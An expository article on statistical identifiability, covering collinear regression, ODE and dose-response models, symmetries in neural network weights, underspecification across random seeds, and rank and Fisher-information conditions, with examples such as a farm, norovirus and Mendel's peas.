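# Non-identifiability in interpretable models: when fitted parameters reveal the true mechanism and when they cannot

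## What does it mean for a model's parameters to be identifiable?

A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable when different values of it always imply different distributions of the observable data, so that unlimited data would single out the true value. If two values imply the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them, and the parameter is non-identifiable. In an early example from economics, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand, as Lewbel recounts in *The Identification Zoo* (2018). The economist Tjalling Koopmans later introduced the term. According to Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, he wanted to distinguish between drawing inferences from a finite sample and finding out what would remain unknown even with infinitely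 many observations.

The second problem matters most for interpretable models. Here, a model is interpretable if people read its parameters as claims about a mechanism, meaning the process that produces the data and determines what would happen under an intervention. For example, they may read a regression coefficient as the effect of a drug, or a rate constant as the speed of a reaction. If nobody reads the parameters this way, it hardly matters that other values would have fitted the data equally well.

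Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, describe student learning with differential equations in which each topic has its own forgetting rate. They warn that "naming a parameter 'forgetting rate' does not make it one". On real student records, their fitted forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, which many researchers would report as a success. But the correlation remained when they destroyed the order of events in the data, even though forgetting depends on that order. The parameter instead reflected how often students answered correctly.

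### One-to-one maps and a farm

A statistical model maps each parameterisation θ, a complete setting of its parameters, to the distribution P(θ) of observable data that it implies. The parameters are identifiable when this map is one-to-one, meaning that different parameterisations always imply different distributions. A parameterisation can include numbers, whole functions or the components of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating explanations of a neural network as parameters inferred from records of the network's computation, which makes it possible to ask whether those records determine the explanation.

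Suppose a farm records crop yield y, fertiliser x₁ and irrigation x₂, and that the true relationship has the form

y = b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + noise.

The farm follows a fixed recipe, so in suitable units x₂ equals x₁ in every row of the records, and the equation reduces to y = (b₁ + b₂)·x₁ + noise. If (b₁, b₂) is (3, 0), only fertiliser affects the crop. If it is (0, 3), only water does. If it is (10, −7), fertiliser has more than three times the effect it has under (3, 0), and water damages the crop. All three settings give y = 3·x₁ + noise, so they assign the same probability to every possible data set. They predict different effects from adding water alone, which the farm never did.

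Parameter values that imply the same distribution of observable data are observationally equivalent, and all the values equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class. Here the equivalence class of (3, 0) is the line b₁ + b₂ = 3, so the sum of the coefficients is identified but the individual coefficients are not. Asking only whether a model is identifiable can therefore miss that some function of its parameters is identifiable even when the parameters themselves are not.

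Basse and Bojinov, whose theory is designed to handle such cases, call the set of values compatible with the observed distribution the identification region. For b₁ that region is the entire real line, because any value works if b₂ makes up the difference. The data therefore carry no information about b₁ by itself. If an agronomist assumes that neither input harms the crop, the region shrinks to the interval from 0 to 3. Economists would then call b₁ set identified, meaning that the data and the assumption together exclude some values but leave more than one. This narrowing depends on the assumption, which the yield records cannot confirm.

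### Structural identifiability, global and local

Structural identifiability concerns what unlimited, noise-free observations of a specified kind could reveal about a model's parameters. For a deterministic model with output f(t, θ) at time t, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call two parameter settings indistinguishable if their outputs agree at every t. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) treats structural identifiability as a property of the equations and the observation scheme together. Collecting more of the same measurements cannot fix a structural failure, but measuring a different output might.

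Structural failures can be harder to spot than a duplicated column. In the bankruptcy model of *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), an intercept γ₀ and a scale parameter λ appear only in the expression γ₀ − k·log λ. Adding any number c to γ₀ and multiplying λ by e^(c/k) leaves this expression unchanged, so the fitted intercept is arbitrary and can't be interpreted as a baseline level of risk. Dropping the intercept fixes the problem without losing anything, because changing λ has the same effect.

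Sometimes only a few settings of the parameters are equivalent. Preston and colleagues give the example of a curve that is the sum of two decays, exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ does not change the curve, so the settings (1, 5) and (5, 1) are observationally equivalent. However, no other setting near (1, 5) gives the same curve. The parameters are locally identifiable, meaning that each setting differs observably from all others in some neighbourhood of it, but they are not globally identifiable, which would require each setting to differ observably from every other admissible setting. The duplicated-input regression is not even locally identifiable, since (3.001, −0.001) gives the same predictions as (3, 0).

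Local identifiability is often enough in practice, provided that information from outside the data can rule out all but one of the candidates. For the two decays, requiring θ₁ to be the larger rate leaves only one solution. Lewbel describes an economic model that leaves two possible values for a coefficient, one positive and one negative, so a theory that determines the sign also determines the coefficient.

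### Practical identifiability

Suppose the farm occasionally departs from its recipe, so that fertiliser and water are no longer identical but have a correlation of 0.99. Different pairs (b₁, b₂) now imply different distributions, so both coefficients are structurally identifiable. They are practically identifiable only if they can be estimated usefully from the finite, noisy data at hand.

For two inputs the standard calculation is short. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is r, the variance of the least-squares estimate of either coefficient is

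(σ²/n) · 1/(1 − r²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n the number of rows. The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor, which *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) uses to generate test data with a chosen degree of overlap between inputs. At r = 0.99 it equals 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. The standard error is about seven times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and the farm needs about fifty times as many rows to get back to the same precision.

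The damage is very uneven, as the variances of three estimates show, in units of σ²/n:

| Quantity estimated | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ alone | 1 | about 50 | no unique estimate |
| b₁ + b₂ | 2 | about 1 | 1 |
| b₁ − b₂ | 2 | 200 | no unique estimate |

The sum gets easier to estimate as the inputs overlap more. All the uncertainty is in the difference, the direction in which (3, 0), (0, 3) and (10, −7) vary. Preston and colleagues make the general point with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about each direction in parameter space. A direction with zero information is a structural failure of identifiability, and one with very little is a practical failure. An analyst who needs only a combination of parameters that can be estimated well may have no problem.

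This also explains how a model can predict well when its individual parameter estimates are nearly uninformative. As long as fertiliser and water keep moving together, forecasts of yield depend almost wholly on the sum. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) warns that models of mechanisms can combine tight predictions with loosely constrained parameter values. Inputs can also overlap far more than they do at 0.99. In a superconductor data set examined in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), one input, a weighted mean of atomic radius, has a variance inflation factor of around 10,000. The other inputs predict it almost perfectly, so the standard error of its coefficient is about a hundred times what it would be without the overlap.

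There is no agreed limit on how uncertain an estimate can be before its parameter stops counting as practically identifiable. Preston and colleagues ask for uncertainty that is "acceptably low", which depends on what the estimate is for. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) states that the concept has no universally accepted mathematical definition and proposes one, under which all parameters are practically identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. This definition is precise, but it would still count the farm's coefficients as identifiable at a correlation of 0.99, or even 0.9999. Preston and colleagues' looser criterion seems closer to what someone reading a coefficient needs to know.

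An estimator, a rule for computing an estimate of a parameter from data, is consistent if its estimate converges in probability to the true value as the data grow, whatever that value is. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.99, least squares is consistent for both coefficients, though it converges very slowly. Lewbel notes that a parameter that is not identified has no consistent estimator, so no estimator is consistent for both coefficients when the correlation is 1.

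### Symmetries in the weights of a neural network

Neural networks are non-identifiable almost by construction. For an input x, a network with one hidden layer outputs a constant plus the sum over its hidden units of a·σ(w·x + b), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and each unit has its own incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a. If the data consist of inputs and noisy outputs, two weight settings that compute the same function are observationally equivalent.

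Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, only reorders the sum. If σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, the parameters can also vary continuously without changing the output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number is cancelled by dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. A layer of d units therefore has d! orderings and d free scale factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, each with ten adjustable scales.

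*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more parameter changes that leave a network's output the same. With the tanh function in place of ReLU, one such change is flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and their product sets how strongly positions in a text draw on one another. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves that product unchanged, so a single column of the query matrix means little by itself.

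With this much redundancy, a sensible goal is identifiability up to a symmetry, which means recovering the parameters except for a stated transformation, such as relabelling or rescaling. Zhao and colleagues define it by requiring that the stated transformations connect every pair of parameter settings in the same equivalence class. Under known conditions, tanh networks meet this standard, with their parameters determined up to relabelling and sign flips.

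Lewbel offers a test from econometrics, where analysts often fix an arbitrary scale, that helps judge whether a leftover symmetry is harmless. Fixing the scale is a "free" normalisation if the meaningful quantities come out the same whichever scale the analyst picks, but it is a substantive restriction if the scale itself means something, for instance when the fitted index is the number of dollars someone would pay. Swapping two hidden units passes the test because nobody's account of a network depends on how the units are numbered. Rescaling a ReLU unit passes if the claim is about which inputs switch the unit on. It fails if the claim is that the units with the largest incoming weights are the most important, since rescaling can produce any ranking by weight size.

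Other equivalences change the mechanism that the parameters appear to describe. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) constructs two of them. The first duplicates a hidden unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The copies always have the same activation, so, as in the farm example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, and one copy could have all of it. The second adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weight. Such a unit might respond clearly to a recognisable pattern while contributing nothing to the output.

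Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a stranger case, with no spare units in it. Two networks take inputs u and v and have three hidden units each:

- Network A: max(0, u + v − 2) + max(0, −u − 1) + max(0, −v − 1) − 6
- Network B: max(0, 2 − u − v) + max(0, u + 1) + max(0, v + 1) − 10

Every unit in B points the opposite way from its counterpart in A. For example, A has a unit that switches on when u + v is large, and its counterpart in B switches on when u + v is small. At u = v = 0, all of A's units are off and all of B's are on, yet both networks output −6. They also agree at every other input, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Reversing a unit therefore leaves behind a linear term, and in this example the three linear terms add up to −4, which is offset by the change in the constant term from −6 to −10. No relabelling or positive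 rescaling turns A into B, and an account of what each unit detects based on B would be the reverse of one based on A.

Ramakrishnan proves that arbitrarily close to any weight setting of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network there is another whose only equivalences are relabelling and rescaling. Such settings may still be rare, because a set can come arbitrarily close to every point and still take up very little of the space. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026) completely describe the equivalences for typical weight settings of one narrow class of deeper networks, but note that equivalence classes beyond one hidden layer remain largely uncharacterised. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues survey, suggest that a ReLU network is more likely to have no equivalences beyond relabelling and rescaling as its width grows, but less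 likely as its depth grows, which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to interpret large models.

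## Why can a model that fits well describe the wrong mechanism?

Parameterisations that are observationally equivalent can still disagree about what would happen if someone intervened. The three coefficient pairs that fitted the farm's records equally well predict these changes in yield when fertiliser (x₁) or irrigation (x₂) changes:

| Change | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (10, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by one, hold x₂ fixed | 3 | 0 | 10 |
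| Raise x₂ by one, hold x₁ fixed | 0 | 3 | −7 |
| Raise both by one | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This disagreement does not affect the quality of the fit, because changing fertiliser alone gives the farm a combination of inputs that is not in the data.

A model can also be wrong about interventions within the range of the data. Suppose the farm had tried every combination of fertiliser and water but had always put more fertiliser on its best soil, without recording soil quality. A model fitted to those records could forecast yields accurately. But its fertiliser coefficient would include the effect of good soil, so adding fertiliser to a poor field would raise the yield less than the model predicted.

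### Identifying the answer to a question

Some questions about a mechanism can be answered reliably even when the parameter estimates are unreliable. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls such a question "identified" when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. If these mechanisms only narrow the answer to a range, the question is "partially identified".

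On the farm, every pair that fits has b₂ = 3 − b₁. Changing the inputs by Δ₁ and Δ₂ therefore changes the predicted yield by

b₁·Δ₁ + (3 − b₁)·Δ₂ = 3·Δ₂ + b₁·(Δ₁ − Δ₂).

The unknown b₁ drops out only when Δ₁ = Δ₂. A farm can therefore rely on the model, whichever pair of coefficients the software returned, if it plans to use a little more of everything in the same proportions, but not if it plans to save money by cutting only fertiliser.

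### How infectious is norovirus?

Researchers have estimated the infectiousness of norovirus by giving volunteers measured doses and recording who became infected. Schmidt, Emelko and Thompson (2020), in *Recognizing Structural Non-Identifiability*, prove that one of the models in this field cannot separate two of its parameters. One is r, the probability that a single virus infects a person who is not immune. The other, a, controls how much the viruses clump together in the dose, which the trials did not measure. If a dose contains N viruses on average, a person without immunity becomes infected with probability

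P = 1 − exp(−ψN), where ψ = ((1 − a)/a) · ln(1 + a·r/(1 − a)).

Since a and r enter the model only through ψ, testing more volunteers or more doses improves the estimate of ψ but leaves a and r undetermined. A low infection rate could mean that most viruses fail to infect, or equally that every virus is infectious but the viruses sit in a few clumps that many volunteers never swallow.

Schmidt and colleagues simulated a trial with 50 people at each of eight doses. A quarter of people were immune, the viruses did not clump, and each virus had a 10% chance (r = 0.1) of infecting a non-immune person. A model that correctly assumed no clumping estimated r at about 0.107. A second model wrongly fixed r at 1 and estimated that the viruses formed clumps averaging 9.3 viruses. Both models reached a log-likelihood of −18.71 (higher is better). When the researchers kept r at 1 but ruled out clumping,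 the log-likelihood fell to −58.03, so measuring the clumping could easily have revealed that r was not 1.

Either model can predict infections from doses prepared in the same way, but the choice between them matters for drinking water. Risk assessors commonly delete the clumping parameter to represent dispersed viruses in environmental waters, and Schmidt and colleagues cite documents from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Health Organization as examples. Deleting it from the false model, while keeping r at 1, overstates the risk from low doses by a factor of 9.3.

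The simulation cannot show how large the error is for the real virus, but the published models share the weakness. Schmidt (2015) reanalysed two of them. One implicitly assumes that nobody in the study was immune. The other allows for immunity but assumes that the remaining people have no defence against even a single virus. Both allow for unmeasured clumping, which can act as a tuning parameter and hide a mistaken assumption. Teunis, Le Guyader and colleagues (2020) later combined the volunteer trials with outbreak data in *Noroviruses are highly infectious but there is strong variation in host susceptibility*. The outbreak data add a new kind of evidence, but in a model like this one they would separate clumping from infectivity only if the degree of clumping in the outbreak were known.

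Schmidt and colleagues also discuss an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 at a Japanese school, where 208 of 828 pupils became infected at an estimated average dose of 31 bacteria. Any dose-response curve through that one point fits perfectly. At one extreme, each bacterium has a 0.9% chance of infecting any pupil. At the other, three quarters of the pupils are immune and a single bacterium is enough to infect any of the rest. The two curves give the same risk at a dose of 31, but their risks at very low doses differ 27-fold.

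### Hidden causes and observed proxies

In the norovirus example, the equations are given and two numbers are uncertain. McCormick considers the more common situation in which the causes are hidden and scientists observe only proxies for them. McCormick argues that proxies alone determine a class of mechanisms rather than a single one, and starts with a case that should be easy. The hidden state consists of separate blocks S₁, …, S_B, and each block has its own measurement, X_b = f_b(S_b), where f_b is one-to-one, so measurement loses no information.

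Even here, by McCormick's first proposition, the hidden blocks are not fully determined. If a second set of blocks explains the same proxies, each new block is an invertible transformation of an old one, and their order may differ if nothing outside the data labels them. The transformation is invertible because both versions of a block can be recovered from the same measurement X_b, so each is a function of the other. For instance, one scientist might take the hidden driver to be the concentration of a toxin, while another takes it to be the logarithm of the concentration and recalibrates the meter to match. A one-unit increase in the driver then adds a fixed amount to the concentration for the first scientist and multiplies it by a fixed factor for the second. They may also disagree about whether two causes add or multiply.

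Measurement noise does not remove the ambiguity. McCormick's second proposition replaces each S_b with g_b(S_b), where g_b is an invertible function, and replaces the noisy measurement with one that first undoes g_b and then measures as before. The proxies keep the same distribution.

These two propositions are milder than they may sound. If the two toxicologists convert their planned interventions along with their units of measurement, they will predict the same results, so the remaining transformation is often as harmless as renumbering the neurons in a neural network. But it matters when someone treats the scale as meaningful. Rival scientific theories usually differ by much more than a change of scale, as in McCormick's historical example.

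In the nineteenth century, many physicians attributed epidemics to miasma, or bad air. Foul smells, damp, sewage and crowding did predict disease, and reforms based on the theory often improved health. But germs would produce much the same pattern, since waste and dirty water carry microbes. Recording more cases in the same way could not have settled the dispute. Evidence that could distinguish the two theories came from comparing people with different water sources and, later, from isolating microbes in the laboratory.

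Suppose two mechanisms imply the same distribution of data but give different answers to a question. McCormick proves that any method that picks one answer from the data will be wrong at least half the time under one of the mechanisms, however large the sample. If the method picks the first mechanism's answer with probability p, that probability is the same under both mechanisms, because the data have the same distribution. The method is then wrong with probability 1 − p if the first mechanism is true and at least p if the second is, and these cannot both be below one half. This is a worst-case bound, so someone with good reasons from outside the data to favour one mechanism can do better.

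### Flexible models on thin data

Measuring many variables can make the mechanism harder to identify, because variables that move together fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. McCormick considers inputs confined to a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. For any model in a sufficiently flexible class, and any region off the surface, another model matches the first everywhere on the surface but differs from it in that region. The second model can be the first plus a smooth bump that is zero outside a small ball in that region.

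The farm's data lie on a line in the plane of its two inputs. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so some observations off that line would identify both coefficients. A flexible model would still be unconstrained wherever there were no data. This is one reason why replacing a simple model with a more expressive one can improve predictions but weaken the case for interpreting the model causally.

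McCormick demonstrates the effect with 22 models (neural networks, random forests and boosted trees) trained on simulated data. The true relationship is y = sin(x₁) + 0.1·x₂ + noise, where x₂ is a slightly noisy copy of x₁, and the 18 other inputs have no effect on y. All the models predict well, with mean squared errors of about 0.003 to 0.005, of which noise alone accounts for 0.0025. But if x₂ varies while everything else stays fixed, their predictions diverge sharply.

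### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance are McCormick's main example of evidence that does separate mechanisms. Mendel crossed pure-breeding peas with round yellow seeds and pure-breeding peas with wrinkled green seeds. The first generation was all round and yellow. Crossing those plants with each other produced round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1.

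McCormick invents a rival mechanism that ignores inheritance and sets shape and colour by two weighted coin flips, each giving the dominant trait (round or yellow) with probability 3/4. The chance of a round yellow seed is then 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the four types appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1, just as in Mendel's theory. The second-generation counts therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but a testcross, which mates a hybrid round-yellow plant with a wrinkled-green one, can. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types from this cross, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1.

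To study what predictive models learn from such data, McCormick trained 60 small neural networks, differing only in their random seed, on simulated second-generation offspring. Another 60 were trained on four labeled types of cross, including the testcross. All 120 networks then predicted the offspring of the testcross. The spread below is the sum of the absolute differences between a network's four predicted probabilities and the group means, averaged over the networks in the group.

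| Networks compared | Second generation only | Labelled crosses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Those close to the best held-out performance | 0.095 | 0.029 |

Among the better-performing networks, those without labelled crosses gave round-yellow offspring an average probability of nearly one half, when the correct figure is a quarter. With labelled crosses, the average probabilities were between 0.24 and 0.26.

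The comparison is somewhat uneven. The first group had seen only one combination of parents, which was not the testcross, while the second group trained on the same cross it had to predict. The result illustrates the problem of limited data well, but it does not show how much the labels alone contributed. The labels are still useful because the parents' appearance doesn't determine what offspring they will have. A round-yellow plant may be pure-breeding or hybrid, and a pure-breeding one crossed with a wrinkled-green plant has only round-yellow offspring.

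### One story from many mechanisms

McCormick argues that large language models add another hazard, called narrative collapse, in which they reduce a set of mechanisms compatible with the data to a single fluent account. An answer that lists several factors avoids this only if it also shows which explanations exclude each other, what each one assumes and what evidence would distinguish them. In a long conversation, later answers may elaborate on the first explanation instead of returning to the alternatives. Scientists do this too, but language models make such accounts quick and easy to produce. McCormick does not measure how often narrative collapse happens and leaves that as an empirical question. The pea experiment provides no evidence about it either, because its networks are small classifiers.

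In the paper, McCormick answers six objections and partly accepts several of them. One is that narrative collapse is only a matter of interface design. McCormick agrees that better interfaces would help, but also wants reporting standards for claims about mechanisms. Another is that identification is too strict a standard for useful science. McCormick agrees that partial evidence can rule out explanations and justify provisional action, and applies the strict standard only to claims of having discovered a general mechanism. It is also fair to object that two mechanisms are equivalent for the purpose of answering a question if they give the same answer to it. McCormick worries that a fluent explanation usually includes further claims that the question doesn't require and the evidence doesn't support.

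McCormick argues that disagreement among many trained models measures uncertainty about predictions, and that models can agree while sharing an unsupported assumption. In the pea experiment, for example, the better networks trained without labelled crosses had a spread of only 0.095, but their average prediction missed the correct one by roughly 0.5 on the same scale.

According to McCormick, more data and larger models help if the new data come from new environments, interventions or measurements. More data of the same kind leaves the worst-case error at one half.

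McCormick argues that scientists who choose the simplest mechanism that fits are making an identifying assumption, which they should declare. The norovirus simulation shows how a preference for simplicity can mislead. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, rewards fit and penalises free parameters, with lower values better. The false model, which fixed r at 1, scored 41.42, while the more general model, which left r free, scored 43.42. The two models fit equally well, so the false one scored better only because it had one fewer free parameter.

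### Underspecification in machine learning

By 2020, training the same model with different random seeds was an established way to look for such disagreements. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors can be different functions with about the same average error, so they need not be observationally equivalent in the strict sense.

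D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model in which β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine little beyond that rate. Growth of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. The model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In their simulation, parameter values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

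Many of the genetic variants used in genetic risk scores are so strongly correlated that researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. Which one they keep hardly affects accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. A score's accuracy on British test data only weakly predicted its accuracy on a "non-British" group, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

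They also trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear relationship with accuracy on distorted ones. Versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. If the training data had only favoured one misleading cue, all the versions should have failed in the same way.

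Later experiments have found the same pattern in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times, each with a different random seed. The word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training corpus and by 8.57 points on a different collection, where the seed that had done best on the first test did worst. More varied training data reduced the seed's effect. With 460 hours of clean speech, in 23 of 30 comparisons the seed affected measures of fairness between groups of speakers more than a deliberate change in audio compression did. With 960 hours of more varied speech, this was true in only 6.

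Seed variation also undermines comparisons between models. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) ran simulations based on medical imaging and assumed that performance varies by about one percentage point between seeds. An apparent advantage of one point was then unreliable for any size of test set, because testing on more patients does not reduce variation from training. They caution that their estimate of seed variation comes from small data sets and may be too high for large ones.

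Other results are more encouraging. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that accuracy on the training distribution tracked accuracy on a shifted one in an experiment with coloured digits when the training labels were clean. The relationship broke down when networks fitted noisy labels exactly, but held if training stopped early. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never reconverged. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that they differ most where data are scarce.

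## Which conditions guarantee that parameters are identifiable?

To prove that a model is non-identifiable, it is enough to find two different parameter settings that imply the same distribution. Proving identifiability is harder because the proof has to rule out every such pair, and there are infinitely many pairs to check one by one. The most direct method is to write the parameter as a formula in quantities that unlimited data would reveal.

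### Solving for parameters from moments

Moments are averages that describe a distribution, such as means, variances and covariances. Suppose the harvest Y depends on the number of acres planted X through

Y = β₀ + β₁·X + ε,

where the noise ε is independent of X. Taking the covariance of both sides with X gives Cov(X, Y) = β₁·Var(X), so β₁ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Two settings that imply the same distribution must agree on this covariance and this variance, and therefore on β₁.

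The argument breaks down if the acreage is recorded with error, a case worked through in Jerry Brunner's University of Toronto lecture *Including Measurement Error in the Regression Model* (2023). The analyst now sees only the farmer's report W = ν + X + e, where ν is a constant bias and e is random error. Let X, ε and e be independent and normally distributed, with variances φ, ψ and ω. There are seven parameters: these three variances, β₀, β₁, ν and the mean of X. But W and Y have only five means, variances and covariances, which determine their normal distribution completely. Two are the means, and the others are

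Var(W) = φ + ω, Cov(W, Y) = β₁·φ, Var(Y) = β₁²·φ + ψ.

Brunner gives two settings that cannot be told apart (all the means are zero in both):

| | β₁ | φ | ω | ψ | Var(W) | Cov(W, Y) | Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

An extra acre adds twice as much to the harvest in the second setting as in the first. An ordinary regression of Y on W gives a slope of 2/4 = 0.5 in both settings, which is lower than the true slope in each.

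The moments still limit the slope. Solving the equations for the two error variances gives ω = 4 − 2/β₁ and ψ = 5 − 2β₁. Both variances must be positive, so β₁ lies between 0.5 and 2.5. According to Lewbel, Ragnar Frisch's 1934 work on measurement error may contain the first published example of set identification.

To identify the slope exactly, Brunner's *Double Measurement Regression* (2022) adds a second measurement of the acreage, such as a satellite photograph. Call the two measurements W₁ and W₂. If their errors are independent, all they have in common is X, so Cov(W₁, W₂) = φ and

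β₁ = Cov(W₁, Y)/Cov(W₁, W₂).

In setting 1 this is 2/2 = 1, and in setting 2 it is 2/1 = 2.

The formula fails if the two measurements share errors, for instance because both count a field that the farmer left fallow. If the errors have covariance c, the formula gives β₁·φ/(φ + c) instead of β₁. In setting 1, c = 1 would reduce the estimated slope from 1 to about 0.67. Brunner recommends making the two measurements as different as possible. In his example of a health study, one measurement of body fat comes from tape and calipers in a doctor's office and the other from submerging the person in a water tank.

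### Why counting equations is not enough

With two measurements of acreage, the model has nine parameters and nine moments, but some parameters are not identifiable. The six variances and covariances determine the slope β₁ and the four variances φ, ψ, ω₁ and ω₂, with one equation to spare. The other four parameters, which are the biases ν₁ and ν₂, the intercept β₀ and the mean of X, appear only in the three equations for the means. Raising the mean of X by one acre, lowering both biases by one acre and lowering β₀ by β₁ leaves all three means unchanged. Brunner stops trying to identify these four parameters, which matters little if the goal is to estimate the slope.

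Having at least as many equations as parameters therefore does not guarantee identifiability, but it is necessary except at unusual parameter values. Under Brunner's rule for smooth moment equations, if there are more parameters than equations, the set of parameter values at which all the parameters are identifiable has zero volume in the parameter space.

In one of his examples of such an exception, two observed variables depend on the same two hidden causes, with the same coefficients β₁ and β₂. The causes are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance between the observed variables is β₁² + β₂². If the covariance is 25, then (3, 4), (5, 0) and every other point on a circle of radius 5 fit equally well. If the covariance is zero, both coefficients must be zero, and the model is identifiable at that point even though it has four parameters and only three equations.

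A better test is whether the equations are redundant. It uses the matrix of derivatives of the moments with respect to the parameters, with one row per moment and one column per parameter. If the columns are linearly independent at the true parameter values, any sufficiently small change to those values alters at least one moment, so the parameters are locally identifiable there. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, describe this full-rank condition as classical and derive an analogous result for models whose unknowns include whole functions.

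### Full rank in linear regression

In linear regression the rank condition concerns only the inputs. Write the model as y = x′b + noise, where x is the vector of inputs, b is the vector of coefficients and the noise is uncorrelated with x. Multiplying by x and taking expectations gives

E(xy) = E(xx′)·b.

If the matrix E(xx′) has an inverse (is non-singular), then b = E(xx′)⁻¹·E(xy) and the coefficients are identifiable. If it has no inverse, x′v is always zero for some non-zero vector v. Adding v to b then changes none of the model's predictions, so the coefficients are not identifiable.

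For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and r elsewhere. Its determinant is 1 − r², which is zero for the farm that followed a fixed recipe.

Checking the correlations between pairs of inputs can fail to reveal that coefficients are not identifiable. Suppose a farm records nitrogen, phosphate and their total, where nitrogen and phosphate are independent with equal variance. The total has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, but the three coefficients are not identifiable because the total is exactly the sum of the other two inputs. A model that includes both x and x² can have the same problem with a single input. If x takes only the values 0 and 1, then x² always equals x, and no amount of such data can separate their coefficients.

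If the inputs have full rank, the regression has one solution, but that solution is the effect of the inputs only if the noise is uncorrelated with them. The farm that put more fertiliser on its best soil could have had full-rank inputs and still got the wrong estimate of the fertiliser's effect.

### Fisher information and Rothenberg's theorem

For models without a convenient formula, a more general test uses the likelihood. The score is the derivative of an observation's log probability density with respect to a parameter. Fisher information is the variance of the score when the data come from the model at that parameter value. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the *New Palgrave* entry *identification*, describe Fisher information as measuring how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the parameter. With several parameters, it is the matrix of the variances and covariances of their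 scores.

Take a normal observation y with variance 1 and mean a + b. The score for a is y − a − b, and the score for b is exactly the same. Each has variance 1 and their covariance is also 1, so the information matrix is

[1 1; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating its rows. Its determinant is zero. Multiplying it by the vector (1, −1) gives zero, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount does not change the mean. Now add an independent observation with variance 1 and mean a − b. It contributes the matrix [1 −1; −1 1], which brings the total to [2 0; 0 2]. The determinant is now 4, and the data can separate a from b.

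Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, for a wide class of models, a parameter setting is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is non-singular there. The theorem requires the matrix to have the same rank at every point near that setting, the density to vary smoothly with the parameters, and the range of possible observations to be the same for all parameter values.

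Without constant rank, a singular information matrix does not guarantee that the parameters are non-identifiable. If the matrix is singular and its rank is constant throughout a neighbourhood, every point there has a direction in which the score is zero for all possible observations. Following these directions from point to point traces a curve of parameter settings that all give the same distribution. If the matrix is singular at only one point, there may be no such curve.

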